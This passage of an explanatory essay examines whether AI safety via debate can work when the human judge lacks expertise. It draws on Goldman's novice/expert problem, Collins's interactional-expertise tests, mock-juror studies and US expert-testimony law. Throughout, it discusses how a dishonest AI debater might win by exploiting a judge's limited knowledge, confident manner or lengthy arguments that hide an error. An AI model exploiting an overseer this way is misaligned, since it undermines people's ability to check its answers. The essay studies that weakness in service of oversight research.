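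Shah said he wouldn't be very worried if the assumption were false, because he didn't expect the gap between debaters and judge to be that large in practice. He also wanted developers to keep the gap small by aligning systems in stages. This surprised the critic, who thought such gaps already separate people, with a new one "every 35 IQ points or so", but gave no evidence for that figure. Shah answered that ordinary arguments are poor evidence of such gaps, because people get far less time and explanation in them than the assumption allows.

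Another participant suggested keeping the gaps small by weakening a strong model with controlled amounts of noise in its internal activity, which would produce a series of models that differ slightly in ability. The critic doubted that this would help much, since particular abilities may appear suddenly even when general capability rises smoothly. Neither Shah nor the critic had measurements of how wide a gap can be before debate stops working.

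### A judge from 1800

Marius Hobbhahn, whom Shah persuaded that refuting a lie is easier than it looks, had imagined a much wider gap between the judge and the debaters. In his thought experiment, you travel back to 1800 and try to convince a random person that you played Fortnite, an online video game, earlier in the day. Your opponent knows as much as you do. The judge has never heard of computers, television or the internet, and Alessandro Volta announced the first electric battery only that year. Hobbhahn's intuition was that debate works well when the judge and the debaters have similar intelligence and a broadly similar understanding of the world, and fails more often when they don't. He thought some concepts might be beyond a particular judge however patiently someone explained them, and could imagine clever people failing to understand something obvious to an AI system.

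Shah replied that the judge doesn't have to understand electricity, only to find one debater's claim about it more plausible than the other's. Shah also argued that a judge above some threshold of reasoning ability could in principle understand any concept through debate, since a debate follows only one path through the enormous tree of explanations. Hobbhahn was convinced and gave up his in-principle objection, though he still expected practical problems with questions that take generations to explain.

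He may have conceded too much to the first reply. What a judge finds plausible depends on what the judge already believes, and in 1800 your opponent's answer to nearly every question would seem more plausible than yours. You would need something the judge could test. With Volta's battery and a long wire, you could move a compass needle from across the room, an effect first reported in 1820. That would be a good start, though still very far from Fortnite.

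Hobbhahn had a related worry about physics. Suppose our present theory is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can sound sensible from the start by arguing within the familiar theory. The honest one must gradually dismantle that theory, and so wins only if the judge listens for long enough. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges to reach a verdict within ten minutes, but schools take years to teach the concept of energy. So the universality assumption could be true and still be of little use to a judge with limited time.

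Shah's position requires a judge who can get to level 3 on whichever claim the debate ends with, however long that takes. Hobbhahn's original position requires one who starts fairly close to level 4 on the whole subject. The critic's example of the box falls somewhere between them, since your boss must at least be able to reach level 2, by learning what energy is, before they can confirm a flaw in an argument about it.

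### Confidence that experts can't spell out

Understanding a concept doesn't by itself give anyone grounds for relying on it. Your boss could fully understand the comparison with a bank account and still wonder why nobody has ever found an account that doesn't balance.

Barnes and Christiano distinguish two ways of knowing: step-by-step reasoning, as in logic and computation, and generalising from data, by recognising patterns or by adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in. A mathematician who counts the primes up to twenty is reasoning step by step. An English speaker who knows that "a big red balloon" sounds right and "a red big balloon" sounds wrong is generalising. Most speakers have never learned a rule for this, but they are right to be confident because they have heard a vast number of such phrases. To prove the point to someone who knows no English, they would have to produce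 hundreds of examples or find a rule that they had never consciously used.

Debate is better suited to step-by-step reasoning than to generalising from cases. If step-by-step reasoning leads from true premises to a false conclusion, at least one step must be wrong, and a debater who finds it can show it to the judge. A bad generalisation may contain no wrong step. It may rest on unusual cases or give some cases too much weight, and the debater who knows better may know this only from having seen more cases. That debater can describe a few of them, but the opponent can describe others.

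Barnes and Christiano observe that human experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write down an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step. This is partly because experts have concepts without which their arguments would be much longer. Experts may also trust those concepts because of experience rather than because they derived them from simpler principles. An honest debater may therefore have to defend a correct answer with a completely different argument from the one that led to it.

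The longer route can also use up the confidence that the expert started with. Suppose an argument needs thirty claims to be true, and a judge is 99 per cent sure of each. If the chances of error are independent, the judge should be only about 74 per cent sure of them all. To reach the expert's 90 per cent, the judge would have to be about 99.65 per cent sure of every claim. Barnes and Christiano ran into something like this with their physics puzzles. They drew up honest arguments as trees of smaller and smaller claims, and two of these trees already had around thirty claims each when less than half written out. To favour the honest debater on the claims at the ends of the branches, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. (A dishonest debater can also take advantage of the length, by making an argument in which nobody can find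 the error.)

For decisions that depend on this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano suggest that we may need some reason to trust what a model has learned from its training data, instead of asking it to justify each answer in a debate. A level 3 judge is of limited help here, because they can't tell whether a generalisation fits thousands of cases that only the debaters have seen. A judge who had seen as many cases as the debaters, and learned as much from them, would be at level 4.

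The distinction between the two ways of knowing is a working hypothesis, and many beliefs rest on both. Conservation of energy, for example, is supported by both a derivation and a long record of experiments. An honest debater might defend whichever support the judge can follow, but the opponent will then attack the rest.

### Fluency without the ability to do the work

Sociologists of science have studied people who understand an expert field without being able to work in it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language, which takes more than learning the jargon. A person can acquire it by talking with the field's practitioners for long enough. Collins and Evans argue that someone with this fluency can make technical judgments as well as the practitioners do.

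Their boldest version of the idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that a person who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using language alone could tell that person from a practitioner. They call this a conjecture and admit that it may be wrong. If it's right, a judge could learn the experts' concepts without learning to do their work. That would be very convenient for debate, which is usually conducted in words.

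Some people already use interactional expertise to make decisions. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, describe it as the medium of communication in scientific peer review and on review committees. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, adds that managers of technical projects use it too. One of them, Gary Sanders, agreed that it was central to his job as project manager of LIGO, an observatory for detecting gravitational waves (ripples in space-time).

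The sociologist Harry Collins began following gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics over meals, though he couldn't do the calculations or help build the apparatus. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes two tests of his fluency in the field. In the first, a physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other physicists in the field then tried to tell which answers came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the test excluded mathematical and personal questions, and that someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, both of which helped Collins.

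The second test, in 2015, is more relevant to debate because people with different amounts of expertise marked the answers. Nine people answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points based on how well its writer seemed to know the physics, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with the research | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
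|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 physicists from other fields | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins just behind their colleagues and well ahead of the physicists from other fields in their department. The social scientists without any background gave everyone much the same mark. Two physicists from outside the field, at another university, also marked the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other marked almost at random, so training in physics wasn't enough to make someone a good marker.

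There were very few markers, and nobody pointed out flaws in the answers to them. A debate might have helped the social scientists see what was wrong with the weaker answers. Still, the marks give some idea of how a judge who doesn't understand the concepts might do when faced with two confident experts and no criticism the judge could use.

Collins marked the answers too, and separated the groups roughly as the specialists did. He comments that recognising a right answer takes nearly as much understanding as giving one. If that were true in general, it would be a problem for debate, which relies on checking an answer being much easier than finding it. His own worst mistake is more encouraging for debate. One question was about what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the physicists had answered it wrongly, because he believed the main problem was the changing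 gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. After many inquiries, he learned that physicists in the field had changed their minds over the previous decade and now thought the main cause was tiny ripples in the ground. A debater could have explained this to him at once. He hadn't noticed his error himself but could confirm it once he had the explanation, which is level 3.

In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, then LIGO's director, about what followed from measurements on a 40-metre prototype of LIGO's planned 4-kilometre detectors. Barish argued that the prototype had already brought noise down to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity and no unknown noise could prevent it. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which strengthens the light by sending it back through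 the instrument. It hadn't, though LIGO would have to. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on such differences. Barish said that of course it could, but that this would be technical noise, which takes hard work to remove but isn't fundamental.

Collins challenged readers who had followed Barish's argument to work out the next question before reading it. Many who understand every word will fail and will think that Barish has won, which is the danger with a level 2 judge. Most of these readers can probably see why the question matters once Collins has asked it, so they are at level 3 on that point. They will find it harder to judge whether the remaining noise was merely technical, because that depends on a sense of which problems hard work can solve. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear exposition can make people feel they understand a science when they don't, and a debate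 judge hears clear expositions from both sides.

*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book *Rethinking Expertise*, summarises the view that people can judge experts by the substance of what they say only if they know more than those experts. *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), by Collins and Martin Weinel, adds that people without sustained contact with a field can't acquire the expertise needed for its technical judgments. But a debate judge doesn't have to decide which debater is the better physicist. Collins could still find out that he was wrong about the wind, even though he could not have ranked the specialists reliably.

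It may also be unclear which experts' language the judge should learn. A review of the book in American Scientist objects that the book's idea of expertise makes sense when one specialty is plainly relevant, but less sense when several compete. A judge who had spent ten years with engineers who analyse single beams might be fluent in their concepts but slow to see why anyone should analyse the whole bridge.

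Even if only one field is relevant, the judge needs people to learn from. Collins and Evans suggest that this kind of fluency would fade or become distorted without contact with people who do the work, and Collins found that his own slipped after he went to fewer meetings for a few years. If only AI systems had the concepts, no person could teach them, and the judge would have to learn them from systems like the debaters, whose honesty is in question.

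## The view that a judge can choose between experts without following their reasoning

A judge who can't learn the debaters' concepts might be able to work out which debater to believe. A patient whose two doctors disagree usually can't reproduce their reasoning, but can ask which of them has treated more cases like this one, or notice that one doctor has no answer to the other's objection. A debate judge who could do something similar might need hardly any knowledge of the subject, even in a dispute about inference.

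Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave philosophers the standard statement of this problem, in which a novice hears two people who both claim expertise and has to decide which is more credible. Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. He stipulates that time, cost or ability prevents the novice from learning the subject before the decision is due, and that the novice has no opinions about the subject firm enough to help choose between the experts.

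### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman distinguishes two ways that listening to a debate can justify a belief. In direct justification, the novice gains good reason to accept an argument's premises and to think that they strongly support its conclusion. For example, a judge who multiplies 601 by 607 is directly justified in believing that 364,807 is not prime. Goldman thinks direct justification is hard when experts disagree. Many of their premises are esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. Novices are also, in his words, "ill-placed to assess the support relations" between evidence and conclusion, so when one expert claims that the support is strong and the other denies it, they can't tell who is right.

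In indirect justification, the novice watches how the exchange goes. Suppose one expert has an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts anything in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true, but may infer that the expert making them probably knows more and is therefore more likely to have the correct conclusion. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority. He means more than debating skill, and he treats it as an indicator that can mislead. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

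Suppose that in the bridge dispute, the first engineer points out that the readings have been climbing all week, and the second changes the subject. A judge who doesn't know what calibration is could still notice that the second engineer didn't answer the point. This takes less expertise than level 2, since the judge only has to recognise an objection and see whether a reply follows.

But a capable AI debater will nearly always have a reply. The second engineer could say that the weather has also been getting hotter all week. To decide whether this answers the objection, the judge must decide whether heat could have raised the readings by that much. That is a question about the support relation, which the judge was supposed to avoid. Indirect justification therefore works best when one side visibly runs out of replies, and systems trained to win debates will learn to avoid that.

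Irving and colleagues give a more favourable example. An amateur who watches two professional Go players play one game can estimate which is better, even though the amateur can't evaluate their moves. But the rules of Go determine who won, and an argument has no such rules unless it ends in something the judge can check. If it doesn't, the judge's impression decides who has won.

### Five sources of evidence about experts

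Goldman lists five sources of evidence for choosing between experts, and how their argument goes is only one of them. He had human experts in mind, who differ in knowledge, training and interests. In debate, both sides are often copies of one model, so most of these differences disappear.

| Source of evidence | With two human experts | With two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One answers objections and the other can't | Still useful, but neither copy knows more than the other |
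| Agreement from other experts | Most of the field sides with one of them | More copies add little; people or different models may add more |
| Appraisals of their expertise, including credentials | One is better qualified | The same for both |
| Interests and biases | One is paid to reach a certain conclusion | Both are rewarded for winning, and they share any bias from training |
| Track records | One has been right more often | The same for both, though debate as a method can have a record |

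The easiest way for a novice to choose between human experts is often to compare their interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests can affect experts' conclusions without anyone lying. Saks (2023) mentions an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files. Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence.

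Two copies of a model that are each rewarded for winning have the same incentive to distort the truth, so the judge can't use their interests to decide which one to trust. Irving and colleagues say that an important difference between debate and legal argument is that no debater has to lie, but this is true only when the debaters choose their own answers.

Agreement from others needs more care, because it looks like evidence even when it isn't. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show why. Suppose a novice wants to know whether a hypothesis H is true and learns that an expert, X, believes it. The novice should multiply the odds on H by a likelihood ratio:

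P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. If X believes 80 per cent of true hypotheses of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, so the novice should be 80 per cent confident. If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice multiplies the odds again, by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

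If Y is as reliable as X and has investigated the matter independently, this ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence rises to about 94 per cent. But if Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the novice learns nothing from Y's agreement. Goldman shows that the ratio is also 1 for a less slavish follower who agrees with X 40 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

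Y's agreement can still be evidence if Y has read X's reasons. Suppose Y looks for objections that X missed, and agrees 90 per cent of the time when X is right but only 45 per cent when X is wrong. The second ratio is then 2, and the novice can be about 89 per cent confident that X is right.

A hundred copies of one model are much more like disciples than independent experts. Asking all of them would average out random slips, but an error that the model learned in training will turn up in most copies, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. A debater can still question separate copies to expose inconsistent answers. Different models may be more independent, but developers train many of them on much the same text, and Goldman notes that even human experts in one field often share influences.

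### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can sometimes check an expert's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in the next century, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An untrained person can also tell whether a repaired air conditioner works. If someone keeps getting such things right, and there were too many possible answers for luck to explain it, the novice can infer that this person knows something. People the novice has verified this way can then vouch for others.

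Two copies of a model have the same track record, so the judge can't use it to choose between them. But developers could build a track record for debate itself by running debates on questions whose answers become known later and counting how often the honest debater wins. A judge who couldn't follow a particular debate could then rely on how well the method had worked on similar questions.

This would be evidence, but it is hard to say which questions are similar. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic. If your new brake pads work, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that your old ones needed replacing. Likewise, a good record on programming puzzles, where someone can run the code, would be weak evidence that debate gives the right answer when engineers disagree about what strain readings mean.

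Levy adds that where experts' track records are easy to read, people have usually used them already, so most of the disputes that persist are ones that track records can't settle. For example, economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether COVID-19 lockdowns did more good than harm, so a novice can't look up which of them predicted the effects correctly.

### What a win means when the debaters are equal

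In Goldman's indirect argument, a judge infers greater expertise from a debater's better performance, and a correct conclusion from greater expertise. The first step fails when two copies of one model debate, because they are equally skilled. But if one copy consistently does better, something other than skill must explain it, and the obvious candidate is that its answer is easier to defend. Similarly, if a chess program plays itself many times from the same position and White nearly always wins, a spectator who can't evaluate the moves still learns that the position favours White.

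This removes a common worry about human debates, that a polished speaker will beat a clumsier one who knows more. But the false answer may still be easier to defend to this particular judge. In the earlier example of the medical test, the wrong figure would sound more like common sense than the right one, however well matched the debaters were.

Repeating the debate doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the honest debater wins 70 per cent of debates overall. If the chance of winning is 70 per cent on every question, and separate debates are independent, the majority result of eleven debates will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But if the honest debater always wins on 70 per cent of the questions and always loses on the rest, the majority result will be right 70 per cent of the time, however often the judge repeats the debate. On the questions the honest debater always loses, repetition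 just makes the judge more confident of the wrong answer. A judge who looks only at who wins can't tell which questions those are.

### Polish, credentials and arbitrary choices

Levy argues that using each of Goldman's sources properly takes the expertise the novice lacks. On dialectical superiority, he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. In public arguments about climate change, both sides can give answers that sound good to a layperson.

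It is easier to find out whether experts agree, but dissenters reply that the consensus comes from groupthink. The novice must then decide whether the experts are independent enough for their agreement to count. This is hard for an outsider to judge, because good scientists depend heavily on one another. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory partly out of trust in people who have studied it more closely, and it takes knowledge of a field to recognise when such deference has gone too far.

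Brewer had made a similar argument about courts in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines two groups of mathematicians who still disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after hearing each other's reasons. Someone gathers about a dozen people who aren't mathematicians, lets both groups address them, and has them decide. Hardly anyone would trust the result, but Brewer finds the procedure disturbingly close to what courts do with scientific evidence.

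The history of the proof supports his argument. Wiles announced it in 1993, but a mathematician reviewing it found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. A jury that relied on reputation in the summer of 1993 would have approved a flawed proof.

Brewer argues that anyone choosing between scientific experts must understand the aims and methods of science, or the choice will be "epistemically arbitrary", with no rational connection to which expert is right. Lay judges and jurors lack this understanding and rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour, so their choices are arbitrary. He concludes that verdicts that depend heavily on these choices are often arbitrary too, and so violate what he calls intellectual due process, a norm that requires courts to reach their decisions by reasoning that isn't arbitrary. He limits the argument to cases where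 a non-expert can't tell from the testimony as a whole which side to believe.

Goldman cites Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Training a debater to win also makes demeanour a worse guide, because it rewards whatever makes the judge more likely to agree, including a confident manner.

Later writers have answered this pessimism in several ways. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that citizens can use a web search to place experts in a rough hierarchy, from people with an undergraduate degree up to active researchers with major awards. Johnny Brennan suggested in 2020 that people could choose experts better by examining how they decide whom to trust. Some philosophers would rather treat an expert as an adviser than as an authority, so a layperson may weigh the expert's advice without simply adopting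 the conclusion.

Levy doubts that credentials can settle lasting disputes, because both sides usually have them. Opponents of the consensus on climate change could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In Levy's view, people use all of Goldman's sources, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts unreliable institutions will use credentials as confidently as someone who trusts reliable ones, but will go wrong. Levy would stop trying to solve the novice's problem and work on helping people to trust better in the first place.

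Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many US judges ignore the science when they decide whether to admit scientific evidence, and offers them a primer on how to assess it. She thus accepts Brewer's complaint and tries to fix the problem by making judges less ignorant, giving up the hope that they can choose well without following the reasoning.

Levy does mention, in the novice's favour, that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. Debate relies on this difference. If both engineers agree that everything depends on whether the gauges share a calibration, the judge learns what matters without having to work it out.

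### Checks with a known error rate

A judge can have evidence that a claim is true without knowing why it is true, and without relying on anyone's manner or credentials. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a person who reviews a model's claim by running small checks. A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it, whatever the model does to avoid being caught.

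For example, a reviewer can check a model's product of two large square matrices (tables of numbers) without knowing how the model found it. The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones and uses it to compare the two sides of the equation, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, and it passes ten checks, each with a fresh random list, less than once in a thousand attempts. The reviewer still has to do the arithmetic correctly.

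An unanswered objection has no such limit. A judge who sees one engineer silence the other doesn't know how often an engineer who is wrong would silence an honest opponent, or whether training will make this more common. Nobody has found a random check known to catch false claims about a failing beam half the time.

### The step from data to opinion in court

Courts have long chosen between disagreeing experts. The experts explain technical matters to judges and jurors who don't know the field, and Irving and colleagues suggest studying when this leads to the truth and when it fails. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, reports that by 1858 the US Supreme Court was complaining that opposite expert opinions could be obtained "in any amount".

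The law of evidence makes a distinction similar to the one between factual and inferential disagreement. *Evidence of Opinion*, a textbook chapter, defines an opinion as "an inference drawn from perceived facts". Witnesses normally report facts and leave the inferences to the jury. Experts can give their own inferences, because jurors may not be able to draw them alone. But when two experts draw opposite inferences, the jurors still have to choose between them.

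In the United States, a trial judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) concerned a man with lung cancer who claimed that PCBs, chemicals at his workplace, had promoted the disease. His experts relied partly on four studies of workers. The trial judge excluded their testimony, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

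The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been entitled to find the four studies an insufficient basis for the experts' opinions. Two of them reported increases in lung cancer but did not suggest a link to PCBs. The third was about exposure to a particular mineral oil, which wasn't necessarily relevant, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The experts had also cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses of PCBs, but Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure and a different kind of cancer.

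A court could accept every result in these studies and still reject the conclusion. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022), a law firm's commentary, quotes the Court's much-cited statement that there may be "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." The Court added that a trial judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. According to Faegre Drinker, this approach later became part of the federal rule on expert testimony.

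Under *Joiner*, a trial judge with no scientific training is therefore expected to examine whether the evidence supports the expert's conclusion, rather than choose the more impressive expert. Such a judge could easily see some of the gaps in the case. For example, once a lawyer has pointed it out, anyone can see that the expert draws a conclusion from a study that its authors declined to draw. This example falls at level 3, with the lawyers searching for the gaps.

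The harder question was whether the studies together supported a conclusion that none supported alone. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought it was scientific for experienced professionals to reach a conclusion by weighing all available evidence. A debater who attacked the studies one by one might do very well against an honest opponent with a good case based on the combined evidence.

Excluding an opinion is also easier than choosing between two. The trial judge only had to find that Joiner's experts hadn't shown enough, and didn't have to decide whether PCBs had promoted his cancer. In a debate, the honest side's argument may also have a gap, but the judge still has to name a winner unless the rules allow them to find that neither side has made its case.

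Two years later, in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, the Court applied the same scrutiny to experts whose knowledge comes mainly from experience. Berger describes the case in *The Supreme Court’s Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. A tyre specialist had inspected a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. The Court let the trial judge exclude his testimony. Experts may rely on experience but must be as rigorous in court as they would be in their own field. A trial judge has to know something about how tyre engineers work to apply that test.

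### Jurors who heard two experts

If the trial judge admits weak testimony, US law relies on the other side to expose it. In *Daubert* (1993), the decision that set out the trial judge's screening role, the Supreme Court said opposing evidence and cross-examination would help jurors deal with shaky but admissible testimony. Psychologists have tested this with mock jurors, who hear or read a trial and give a verdict that has no legal effect.

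In one experiment, jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert. The researchers varied the quality of the methods behind the expert's testimony and how the prosecution replied. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who discussed the first expert's methods. If an opposing expert helps jurors reason, the jurors should have kept trusting sound testimony and come to distrust flawed testimony.

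The jurors became sceptical of all the expert testimony. They returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution called an expert, whether the defence expert's methods were sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed those methods. The jurors' doubts were therefore no guide to which testimony was flawed, much like the agreement of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector.

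The result is discouraging for debate because some jurors had an expert to discuss the weaknesses for them. They only had to tell whether a criticism was sound, while a judge at level 4 would have to find the flaw unaided. But the jurors read a finished transcript, so they couldn't ask questions, and neither expert had to pursue the disagreement until it narrowed to a single small claim.

A second experiment, with 155 mock jurors, looks more encouraging. In the sexual assault trial they judged, an expert gave invalid testimony about matching hairs. More jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of the method, while instructions from the judge made no difference. The researchers concluded that opposing experts might be an effective safeguard. But because the hair testimony was invalid, jurors who had come to distrust all experts would also have acquitted more often.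 To distinguish better judgment from general doubt, an experiment must also include sound testimony, as the first one did.

In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett ran three studies to find out why the safeguard fails. She cites social psychology research suggesting that people can learn to judge scientific quality in a more sophisticated way. If jurors can learn this, debate judges probably can too, though they would then be choosing based on the reasoning.

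Legal scholars have long feared the opposite mistake, that lay people give expert testimony too much weight, and Saks reports that this worry is common. Both fears could be justified if jurors tend to believe a lone expert but doubt both experts when a second one disagrees. If debate judges behaved this way, adding an opponent would do little except lower their confidence.

### How well judges understand scientific criteria

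Trial judges hear far more experts than jurors do, so they might be expected to do better. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested four things for them to consider: whether a theory can be and has been tested, the method's known error rate, whether the work has been peer reviewed, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Judges need some grasp of the reasoning to assess the first two, while the last two depend on what other experts think.

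Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 US state trial judges about these criteria in a study published in 2001. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role of screening evidence, but only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that some test must be able to prove a scientific theory wrong, and only 4 per cent of error rate. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance.

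The judges could perhaps have spotted an untestable claim without being able to explain the term, but an experiment on judges' decisions found a similar weakness. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making science clear in court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes an experiment she ran with Bradley McAuliff. They gave judges a description of testimony that a social psychologist planned to present in a workplace sexual harassment case, and varied the quality of the research behind it. Flaws in the research made no real difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony. No opponent pointed out the flaws to these judges, so the experiment shows that they weren't at level 4, but not whether they could have reached level 3 with help.

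If trial judges rely mostly on general acceptance, they are using one of Goldman's indirect sources, and often a good one. A debate judge would need a comparable source, but for a question that only AI systems can answer, there may be no scientific community whose acceptance the judge could check. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, proposes bringing peer review into the courts to make up for judges' weak grasp of science, which would again leave the assessment to people who can follow the reasoning.

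### The proposed science court

An earlier American proposal would have replaced the lay judge. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, called for an institution to rule on the scientific questions behind public controversies. A task force of a presidential advisory group developed the idea, which became known as the science court, and proposed a trial run in 1976.

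Each side of a dispute, for example over the safety of a food additive, would have an advocate with scientific training. The advocates would first list the facts their cases depended on. Statements that both accepted would stand, and the advocates would argue about any that either challenged, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists. The panel would publish its findings on the disputed facts without recommending what the government should do.

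The panel members were to be able scientists from neighbouring fields, with no obvious connection to the dispute. They would know enough to follow technical evidence and test an argument, but wouldn't have spent their careers defending one of the answers. This was meant to guard against bias shared by a whole field, which Goldman also considers a serious problem. A novice will find such a bias very hard to detect, because the experts who might confirm or criticise a claim share it.

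On this reference's scale, such a panel would be at level 2 or 3 on most questions. How often it reached level 3 would depend on how far its members' training carried over. Training can carry over less than one expects. In Collins's test, for example, an outside physicist marked the answers almost at random. Unlike that physicist, though, the panel would have had time, advocates and cross-examination.

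Critics objected mainly to the idea that a panel could rule on the facts and leave everything else to politicians. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, among others, argued that facts and values are too entangled in these controversies to separate cleanly. People have to decide which facts matter, how to interpret incomplete data and how much evidence they need to call something dangerous. Scientists often disagree more about these judgments than about any measurement.

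The mouse studies in *Joiner* show the difficulty. Both advocates could accept that infant mice developed tumours after huge doses of PCBs, so that statement would go on the agreed list. Whether the finding applies to an adult worker with a much smaller exposure depends on how one extrapolates from high doses to low ones and from mice to people. If the panel treated that as a question of fact, it would be ruling on an interpretation about which competent scientists might reasonably differ, but declining to rule would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The federal government never held the trial that the task force had proposed.

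## Disputes over how to weigh or frame agreed facts

Supporters of decomposition expect debaters to break even a dispute like the one over the mouse studies into steps a layperson can check, but critics expect the debaters to reach a step that only someone with experience in the field can judge. The bridge dispute, with some numbers added, partly supports both views.

### Three readings and two answers

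Before looking at the gauges, both engineers put the odds that the beam is failing at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. They also agree that each gauge is twice as likely to read high when the beam is failing as when it is sound. All three gauges then read high.

If the gauges err independently, each reading doubles the odds that the beam is failing. Three readings raise the odds from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 2/3. But if all three gauges repeat one error, the second and third readings were certain to match the first, so they add no evidence. The odds then double only once, to 2:4, a probability of 1/3.

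Each reading was high, and each doubles the odds when taken alone. The engineers disagree only about how much the readings together should change the odds, so challenging the readings one at a time can't settle the dispute.

Even a rare shared error can matter a great deal. Suppose each of three gauges reads high 80 per cent of the time on a failing beam and 40 per cent of the time on a sound one. Some of these high readings come from a faulty reference, which makes all three read high whatever the state of the beam. The gauges are otherwise independent.

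| How often a faulty reference makes all three gauges read high | Probability that the beam is failing |
|---|---|
| Never | 67% |
| 1 time in 20 | 57% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| 1 time in 4 | 35% |

The figures for a single gauge are the same in every row, so each row is consistent with everything the engineers have accepted. A lay judge can infer from the comparison with clocks that the answer is probably below 67 per cent, but not how far below. To work that out, the judge would have to know how often technicians set gauges against a bad reference.

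### Adding up the evidence

Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, until the debate narrows to a single consideration. They thought this would work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but weren't sure it would work in general.

Independent evidence does combine by addition if the debaters count doublings of the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are two doublings below even, or −2. Each high reading adds 1, so the total is +1, or odds of 2 to 1. A debater who claimed a total of +2 would have to overstate at least one item, and the opponent could pick that item, as in the debate about primes.

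When the readings depend on one another, the total can be wrong even though every item is right. The debaters can fix this by redefining the second item as what the second reading adds for someone who already knows the first, and the third item as what the third reading adds for someone who knows both. If the gauges repeat the same error, both items are 0 and the total is −1, or odds of 1 to 2. The first engineer, who wants to count the second reading in full, now has to write down a 1 for the second item, which the opponent can attack.

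Probability theory lets us break the weighing of any body of evidence into small steps, as supporters of decomposition claim. But a small step may still be hard to judge. With thirty pieces of evidence, the last step is to judge how much the thirtieth adds for someone who knows the other twenty-nine, and perhaps no engineer has ever seen that combination.

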